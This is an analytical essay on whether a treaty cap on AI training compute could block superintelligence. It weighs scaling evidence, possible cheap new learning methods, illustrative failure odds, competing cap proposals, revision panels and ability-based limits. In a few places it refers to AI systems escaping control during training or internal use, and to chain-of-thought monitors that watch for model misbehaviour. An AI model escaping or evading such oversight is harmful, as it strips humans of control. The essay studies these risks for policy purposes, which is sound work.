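Many researchers expect language models to reach superintelligence without a paradigm change. Genewein and colleagues offer some theoretical support, based on AIXI, an idealised agent defined by their co-author Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, giving simpler explanations more weight, and then chooses the actions that promise the most reward over time. No computer could run it, but it shows that very good prediction combined with planning is enough for general intelligence. Pre-training a huge model to predict text can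 be seen as a rough, practical version of AIXI's prediction, and reasoning and reinforcement learning supply some of the planning. Genewein and colleagues say that these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

Recent results are more persuasive. The report's list of what AI systems have done at great expense includes a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form a computer can check. AI also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These systems came from the existing line of development. The results are evidence against Byrnes's idea that imitation limits language models to existing human knowledge, at least in fields where a computer can check the work. They are weaker evidence about fields where it can't, which probably include founding a billion-dollar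 company.

Even the optimists' case involves more than adding compute. Genewein's group reports a fairly broad consensus that the basic recipe is not enough for human-level AI, and expects that further inventions will be needed in practice. They still think scale alone could work, because they find it hard to argue that millions of fast copies of a human-level AI would not amount to superintelligence.

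If the scaling view is right, a new learning method matters less, because developers might reach superintelligence by scaling current methods first. But a cap on training compute would slow scaling and leave more time for someone to find a new method. A government that adopted a cap because it believed in scaling would therefore have to worry more about new methods than it did before.

### New methods usually need scale first

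Past breakthroughs give some reason to doubt that a superintelligence could be built in a basement. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. AlexNet, which began the modern boom in neural networks in 2012, was trained on two gaming cards in less than a week, but it could only label pictures. Grok 4 came more than a decade later and took hundreds of millions of times more compute.

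In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader named Ryan predicts that a brain-like method would follow the same pattern, with weaker versions coming first and developers using huge amounts of compute to make up for their flaws. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also doubts that developers would master a simple core quickly. He says a 30-page guide could explain most of what matters in a modern language model, but working it out took many years of research.

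Ryan disputes the AlphaZero comparison too. Based on how AlphaZero's skill rose with compute, he estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human's would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. If a new method needed 10²⁵ FLOP to match a skilled human, it would need between 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to reach superintelligence. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be in the middle of that range.

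He thinks developers could also smooth the path by training an early brain-like system on human text. Byrnes doubts this would help, because a pure imitator learns to repeat a baffling remark when a person would ask what it means. He therefore expects a system mixing the two kinds of learning to be no better than a language model.

If Ryan is right, a cap might block the first version of a new method. But developers would keep reducing the compute it needs, and he too expects them to match the brain's efficiency eventually. So Byrnes's scenario could still happen, but later.

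### Evolution may have paid for the search

A child's quick learning may also depend on hundreds of millions of years of evolution. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes a small version of this in machines. Ordinary networks learn a wide range of things from very many examples. Networks that had first been trained at length on how to learn could pick up new tasks from few examples, but only within a narrow field. Someone who counted only the training on the new tasks would overestimate how efficiently these networks learn.

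Comparisons between human and machine learning can also leave out life experience. A teenager may learn to drive in thirty hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, describes those hours as fine-tuning after about two decades of pre-training. Byrnes agreed that comparing thirty hours of lessons with all of a self-driving car's training data is unfair.

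How much this matters depends on how much of the brain's skill evolution built in. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views. The first is that the brain is a messy collection of evolved modules with much of their skill built in. The second is that it is mostly one general learning algorithm, which the uniform structure of the cortex seems to support. The size of the genome also favours the second view. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times as much as the genome, so evolution cannot have passed down anything like a trained language model.

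A learning method can be short and still be very hard to find. One of Byrnes's commenters adds that evolution works by small steps, each useful on its own, so the brain probably combines many innovations that researchers would have to discover one by one. Another replies that a copy of a steam engine may do nothing until the last part is in place.

The objection therefore gives a good reason to expect a long search, but a cap applies only to the training run that follows. That run could be small if the search produces a short recipe. The objection supports a cap only if each new system would have to learn the missing ingredient again, using a lot of compute.

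### Whether anyone would see it coming

Byrnes expects few early signs of a better method, so supporters of a cap might get little warning that they need to tighten it. He thinks the new systems would look less useful than language models until shortly before they reached superintelligence, and would attract about as much attention as any other small research field. Cheap training would also remove the need for investors, so the developers would have no reason to launch an early product. Tests might mislead too, since a system that keeps learning could fail a test and work out the answer later.

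*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a proposal on the writer Gwern's website, suggests training extremely large networks with unusually big adjustments to their weights, in the hope that they will settle on general rules instead of memorising their data. Nobody has shown that this would work. If it did, such a network should need little data and compute, but by design it would perform poorly until the end of training.

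There would be much more warning in Ryan's picture, because large clusters and partly automated research are hard to miss. That warning would be useful only if governments could act on it before the method spread. Researchers in this field usually publish, and others can copy a published algorithm without building a factory.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Anyone can object to any policy by imagining an invention that defeats it. Cryptographers have never proved that the codes protecting online payments can't be broken quickly. They choose keys long enough to resist known attacks and add a margin, and this is widely accepted as sensible.

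Sudden breakthroughs also look historically unlikely in a field with so much money at stake. Byrnes concedes that profitable inventions rarely turn up many years after they first became possible, though his exceptions include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. One commenter offers a better reason why a cheap method might have gone unnoticed until now, which is that few people could afford the experiments. A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime of computation by the commenter's estimate, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. The commenter put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at about 20 per cent even if progress with language models stalled.

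Superintelligence differs from an arbitrary imagined invention in two ways. The brain shows that something of the kind is possible, which nobody can say of a fast way to break codes. Physics also offers little help in setting a lower limit on the compute needed. Genewein's group notes that theoretical limits on computation are a poor guide to what approximations that use little compute can achieve, and that for many problems the only way to find out may be to build the approximation and run it.

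The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a possible breakthrough as certain. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". If every year in that range were equally likely, the chance of its arriving within ten years would be 25 per cent. Someone who thought his low figure for training compute had a one-in-five chance of being right would then put the risk of a ten-year cap failing at about 5 per cent. Governments accept risks of that size in other treaties, though rarely when they believe that failure would be irreversible. A larger safety margin would not help much with this risk, because a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP just as a cap of 10²⁷ would.

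## Choosing a cap when the requirement is unknown

Governments often set limits before anyone knows where the danger begins. Engineers build flood walls without knowing how high the next flood will be, but they have records of past floods and can raise the wall later. Negotiators choosing a cap on training compute have no records of past superintelligences and may get no chance to lower the cap later, but they can still reason about the odds that a given cap is low enough.

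### An example with invented odds

Suppose the negotiators agree that, with the methods available on the day they sign, the compute requirement lies between 10²⁷ and 10³⁵ FLOP, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. Each of the eight orders of magnitude then has a 12.5 per cent chance of containing the requirement. These odds are only an illustration. The bottom of the range is about twice the estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and the top is about three times the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

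A cap fails if the requirement is at or below it. For a cap of *C* FLOP, with methods that become *g* times as efficient each year, the chance that the cap has failed after *y* years is

chance of failure = (log₁₀ *C* − 27 + *y* × log₁₀ *g*) / 8

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP has a 12.5 per cent chance of failing on the day of signing. After three years of threefold software progress the chance is 30 per cent, and after three years of tenfold progress it is 50 per cent. At 60-fold, the highest published estimate, it would be 79 per cent.

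The negotiators could instead start from the risk they are willing to accept. A 5 per cent risk on the day of signing allows a cap of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If progress is tenfold a year, they would have to lower the cap to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ by the end of three years to keep the risk at 5 per cent. That is less than the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 and about an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4, so a cap meant to block only superintelligence would also forbid training runs as large as those companies were doing in 2023.

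Ability would fall less than FLOP. If better methods help small runs as much as large ones, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the three years would produce a model about as good as a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Developers could then train models about as capable as the best that were legal on the first day, but not much more capable.

The cautious cap, which gives a 5 per cent risk on the day of signing, would also probably be much too strict. The middle of the range is 10³¹ FLOP, 4,000 times that cap, and there is a 57.5 per cent chance that the requirement is more than a thousand times the cap. A government that chose it would most likely be forbidding harmless runs, and would have no way to find out whether it was.

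The top of the assumed range hardly affects the result. If it were 10³⁷ instead of 10³⁵, the risk from a 10²⁸ cap would fall only from 12.5 to 10 per cent. The bottom of the range has a much larger effect. If the range started at 10²³, the same cap would have a 42 per cent chance of failing on the first day, and a 5 per cent risk would require a cap of about 4 × 10²³. Biological anchors and the Direct Approach mostly give amounts of compute that might be enough, so they are more useful for setting the top of the range than the bottom.

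A new learning method that needs little compute is even harder to allow for. If someone gives a one-in-twenty chance to Byrnes's scenario, in which 2 × 10²² FLOP is enough, any cap above that figure uses up their whole 5 per cent allowance.

### What a tenfold step is worth

Choosing a cap requires judging how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. Within the range of the example, each tenfold increase in the cap adds 12.5 percentage points to the risk. If the arrival of an uncontrolled superintelligence counts as a loss of 100 units, each tenfold increase adds an expected loss of 12.5 units. The increase is worthwhile only if the additional AI it permits brings more than 12.5 units of benefit.

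If every step brought the same benefit, the best policy would be a cap at the bottom of the range, 10²⁷ FLOP, for a benefit below 12.5 units per step, and no cap for a benefit above that. A cap in between makes sense only if the benefits shrink from one step to the next or the risk is greater at some scales than at others, and nobody has measured either.

Two governments could therefore agree on the odds and still choose caps eight orders of magnitude apart. One that expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone will think hardly any benefit justifies raising the cap, while one that expects people to keep control will think most increases are worthwhile.

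### The caps that campaigners propose

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them would ban all training runs above a specific amount of compute. They are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The last column of the table applies the invented odds to each cap.

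| Proposal | Prohibits runs above | Regulates runs above | Limit on a cluster's speed | Illustrative chance of failure after three years at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none listed | 0% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none listed | none listed | 12.5% |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 37.5% |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 37.5% |

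The proposals give different reasons for their caps. Scher and colleagues explain theirs most fully, arguing that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and that a cap set too high would do enormous harm. They and their colleagues at MIRI also expect a treaty to take effect one to two years after they wrote, by which time better methods will have made a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive. If methods improved tenfold each year and the treaty took two years, their cap would allow runs about as productive as a cap of 10²⁶ would have allowed when they proposed it.

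Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP, which regulatory proposals often cite as an initial ceiling, but they don't base the figure on an estimate of the compute requirement. They argue for using compute as a measure rather than for this particular figure, on much the same grounds as Pistillo and colleagues.

The two caps at 10²⁷ FLOP come closest to banning only superintelligence, since nearly all models with published compute estimates fall below them. Both plans also require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, so officials would examine individual runs between that level and the ban. A cluster running at Miotti's speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so developers would give up before reaching the cap. At Aguirre's limit, the same run would take a little under four months.

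The people behind all four proposals want to stop dangerously powerful AI, but their caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Part of the gap exists because Scher and colleagues also want to stop systems that could automate AI research, which may take less compute to train than superintelligence.

### The driver in the fog

In its post on its thresholds, MIRI starts from the same aim as a superintelligence-only cap, which is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. MIRI concedes that a threshold set too low would give up a huge amount of value. But it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". Senator Sanders used almost the same image to defend his bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

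The comparison assumes that nobody can correct a cap that is too high, whereas governments can raise one that is too low and lose only the benefits of the intervening years. Someone who expects a first superintelligence to be containable would see a cap that is too high as a recoverable mistake, and might reasonably favor continuing development more slowly.

MIRI adds that the cliff may be close. AI companies say they can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal signs suggest that AI is speeding up AI development inside the companies. If models able to do AI research became widespread, inspectors would find it harder to verify a ban on such research.

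MIRI set out to cap only superintelligence, unlike people who would freeze AI at its present level, for example because they worry about jobs. It hopes that the dangerous level is well above today's best models, but because it doesn't know how far above, it recommends a much stricter cap that would keep new models below today's frontier. The precautionary argument can justify a cap, but not one that permits everything short of superintelligence.

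### What a low cap gives up

MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so its cap would forbid runs that many ordinary companies can afford. To reduce the loss, MIRI would let people keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above the cap, and would let governments grant exceptions for things like self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. The main loss would be the general-purpose models that nobody has trained yet, and the size of that loss depends on how good those models would have been.

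Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the loss would be too large. In an essay of 30 November 2026 that Common Dreams quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. In his review of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause that China does not join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone. A treaty cap would bind everyone, so Amodei's only remaining arguments against it are his claims about benefits and safety. MIRI disputes the claim about safety.

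Some critics instead oppose compute thresholds altogether because of this uncertainty. The best-known statement of this view is a 2024 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so quickly, that thresholds like those governments had adopted were likely to fail. MIRI accepts much of her evidence and cites her on better algorithms and data, post-training and inference compute, and the ambiguous rules for counting FLOP.

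These weaknesses show that a threshold is unreliable, but it can still reduce risk. Suppose that three years after signing, with tenfold software progress, a developer carried out the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run that Epoch AI thought would be feasible by 2030. In the example, that run would have a 66 per cent chance of being large enough for superintelligence. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would reduce the chance to 50 per cent. Whether that reduction justifies the cap depends on what the cap forbids and on whether it makes governments complacent. Hooker's argument is strongest against the view that complying with a cap proves safety.

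### Revising the cap

The simplest reply to the objection is that the cap doesn't have to be permanent. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a standing panel of experts that can act quickly, and they point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

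They also suggest that the panel keep a broad set of ability tests and adjust the cap whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous record holder. They don't want to use the tests as the limit, because tests cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of, and they recommend a large safety margin until the tests improve.

The panel would measure how fast the requirement falls as it went, so it would not need to know the rate in advance. If progress is tenfold a year and the panel meets once a year, each cap has to include enough margin for the year until the next meeting. To keep the risk at or below 5 per cent, the panel would set the cap at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year, 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the second and 2.5 × 10²⁴ in the third. A fixed cap would have to be at the third-year level from the start, so annual revision gives developers two years under a higher cap. If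 progress turned out to be only threefold a year, the panel could set the third year's cap at about 9 × 10²⁵, nearly 40 times higher.

But the panel would be measuring progress on abilities that models already have. The compute needed for superintelligence could be falling at a different rate, which no test can measure. Annual reviews also give no protection against a sudden drop of several orders of magnitude between meetings.

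Governments might also want to raise the cap after larger runs turn out to be harmless. Suppose developers train at 10²⁸ FLOP, making the best use they can of the methods available on signing day, and don't get superintelligence. The range in the example then shrinks to seven orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10³⁵, and the next tenfold step has a one-in-seven chance of crossing the requirement instead of one in eight. After another harmless step, the chance would be one in six. Each harmless step therefore makes the next one slightly more dangerous, as long as the negotiators still believe in the top of the range. Raising the cap step by step is a slower version of the experiment that the cap exists to prevent. It would be much safer if models just short of superintelligence gave clear warning, but under the premise about correction, they don't.

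### Holding the methods still

A government could also try to stop the requirement from falling. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make their proposed treaty impossible to verify. They would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblower protections. They write that these bans would be narrow at first but might expand.

If the bans worked, they would stop the steady fall in the requirement and prevent the sudden arrival of a new method. They might also narrow the spread of the estimates. MIRI thinks that if progress in algorithms and data stopped, forecasters could perhaps make solid predictions from scaling laws, though it would still be uncertain how log-perplexity translates into ability.

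In the example, a complete freeze would keep the risk from a 10²⁸ cap at its initial 12.5 per cent for as long as it lasted. If the bans only slowed tenfold progress to about threefold, the risk after three years would be 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much research bans could slow the fall, so no one knows which result to expect.

Research bans fit a low cap better than a high one. A cap meant to block only superintelligence would let a large industry keep building and selling models just below the limit, and companies would want to make those models cheaper to train. The same improvements would lower the compute needed for superintelligence. A government could ban research into them, but that would restrict the ordinary work of the companies the cap was supposed to leave alone.

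### Using compute only to trigger scrutiny

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI regulation, argued in 2024 that training compute works best as an initial filter. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar argument. California's SB 53 uses a filter of this kind, with the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anthropic proposed a similar rule for the United States in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework, report on risks at least every six months and tell the regulator about serious security incidents within 15 days. An agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Officials would review the criteria at least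 once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall.

A trigger doesn't have to separate superintelligence from everything else, so it doesn't need the first premise, provided the examination finds the danger in time.

Critics object to that proviso. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that approving models case by case is doomed to fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to tell how dangerous a model could become. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Mowshowitz similarly doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

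Testing before release may be early enough for AI that is dangerous only when people misuse it. But a system that might escape control during training or internal use has to be assessed before the training run, when there is nothing to test and officials again have to estimate what a given amount of compute will produce.

### Limiting log-perplexity or tested ability

The proposals of November 2026 try to limit something closer to ability instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested that developers agree on a level of log-perplexity, combined with other measurements, and not go beyond it until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI. His example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down. Developers would then agree on the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety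 Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date. OpenAI later added that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

Log-perplexity accounts for software progress in pre-training, which a FLOP count misses. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same score with a tenth of the compute, a limit on the score doesn't need to change. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR researcher speaking in a personal capacity in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, called log-perplexity a much better direction than compute alone. An inspector could also track the score during training and stop the run at the limit.

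So a log-perplexity limit addresses much of the problem that the compute requirement falls over time, but not the other problems. Developers can greatly improve a model after pre-training without changing its score, as o1 and o3 showed, and a new learning method that didn't predict tokens would have no score. Nobody knows how low log-perplexity would have to be for superintelligence, so estimates would still vary widely, but in log-perplexity instead of compute, and a gap of 0.02 might matter as much as an order of magnitude of compute.

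Amodei's essay relies more on tests of what models can do. It lists five elements for a law: risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent testing, outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, a limit on how quickly companies may use new models to build their successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes the last element as a halt to development once a model crosses set thresholds. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to limit speed. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

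Tests of ability answer more of the objection than log-perplexity does. They apply however a developer trained the model, so the results reflect software progress, reinforcement learning and new methods, and nobody has to estimate a compute requirement. The waiting period gives evaluators time between generations. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed periods are too short and says nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

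Relying on tests has the same weakness, because it assumes that mistakes can be corrected. Evaluators can only test a model that already exists, which is why MIRI's proposal limits FLOP instead. Testing works only if each generation is a small enough step beyond the last for evaluators to see danger approaching, and OpenAI's sudden results in mathematics are a reason to doubt that the steps will be that small.

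Combining a compute cap with a limit based on model tests would cover some of the gaps in each. The cap would restrict how far one run could go beyond the last tested model, and tests on that model would inform the next cap. The cap would then only have to keep each step small, although an unexpected improvement in method could still turn a modest increase in FLOP into a very large increase in ability.

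### Whether low caps fail too

The objection to a superintelligence-only cap applies only in part to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap that low isn't meant to permit every weaker system, so only half of the first premise applies to it. It has to lie below the compute superintelligence requires, but it doesn't have to lie above the largest harmless run. The estimates of that requirement can also span any number of orders of magnitude without undermining the cap, as long as they all lie above it.

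The evidence for a low cap is also stronger. Developers have trained dozens of models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none of them is a superintelligence. Those runs cover many combinations of existing methods, though not all. Few runs have come near 10²⁷ FLOP, so a government that set the cap there would be relying on forecasts for runs that nobody has made.

That evidence weakens over time because every harmless run used the methods of its day. It supports a low cap only while research bans hold or the cap keeps falling. In the example, if progress is tenfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has no chance of failing for three years, but its risk then rises by 12.5 percentage points a year, as fast as that of any higher cap. If progress is 60-fold a year, the risk is 29 per cent after three years.

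A method that needs as little compute as the one Byrnes describes could defeat both kinds of cap. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post thinks superintelligence might be possible with as little as 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 chip could perform in a little over a day, and concludes that governments should make plans that don't depend on enforcing such a limit. Lowering even a much higher cap makes it harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are easier to hide.

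Someone who accepts MIRI's two gambles, that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little with existing methods and that 10²² FLOP is too little with secret ones, can support the treaty without knowing the compute requirement to within ten orders of magnitude. Someone who supports a 10²⁷ cap that permits everything below it has to believe that the requirement is above 10²⁷ and will stay there while thousands of researchers legally look for ways to get more capability from less compute.
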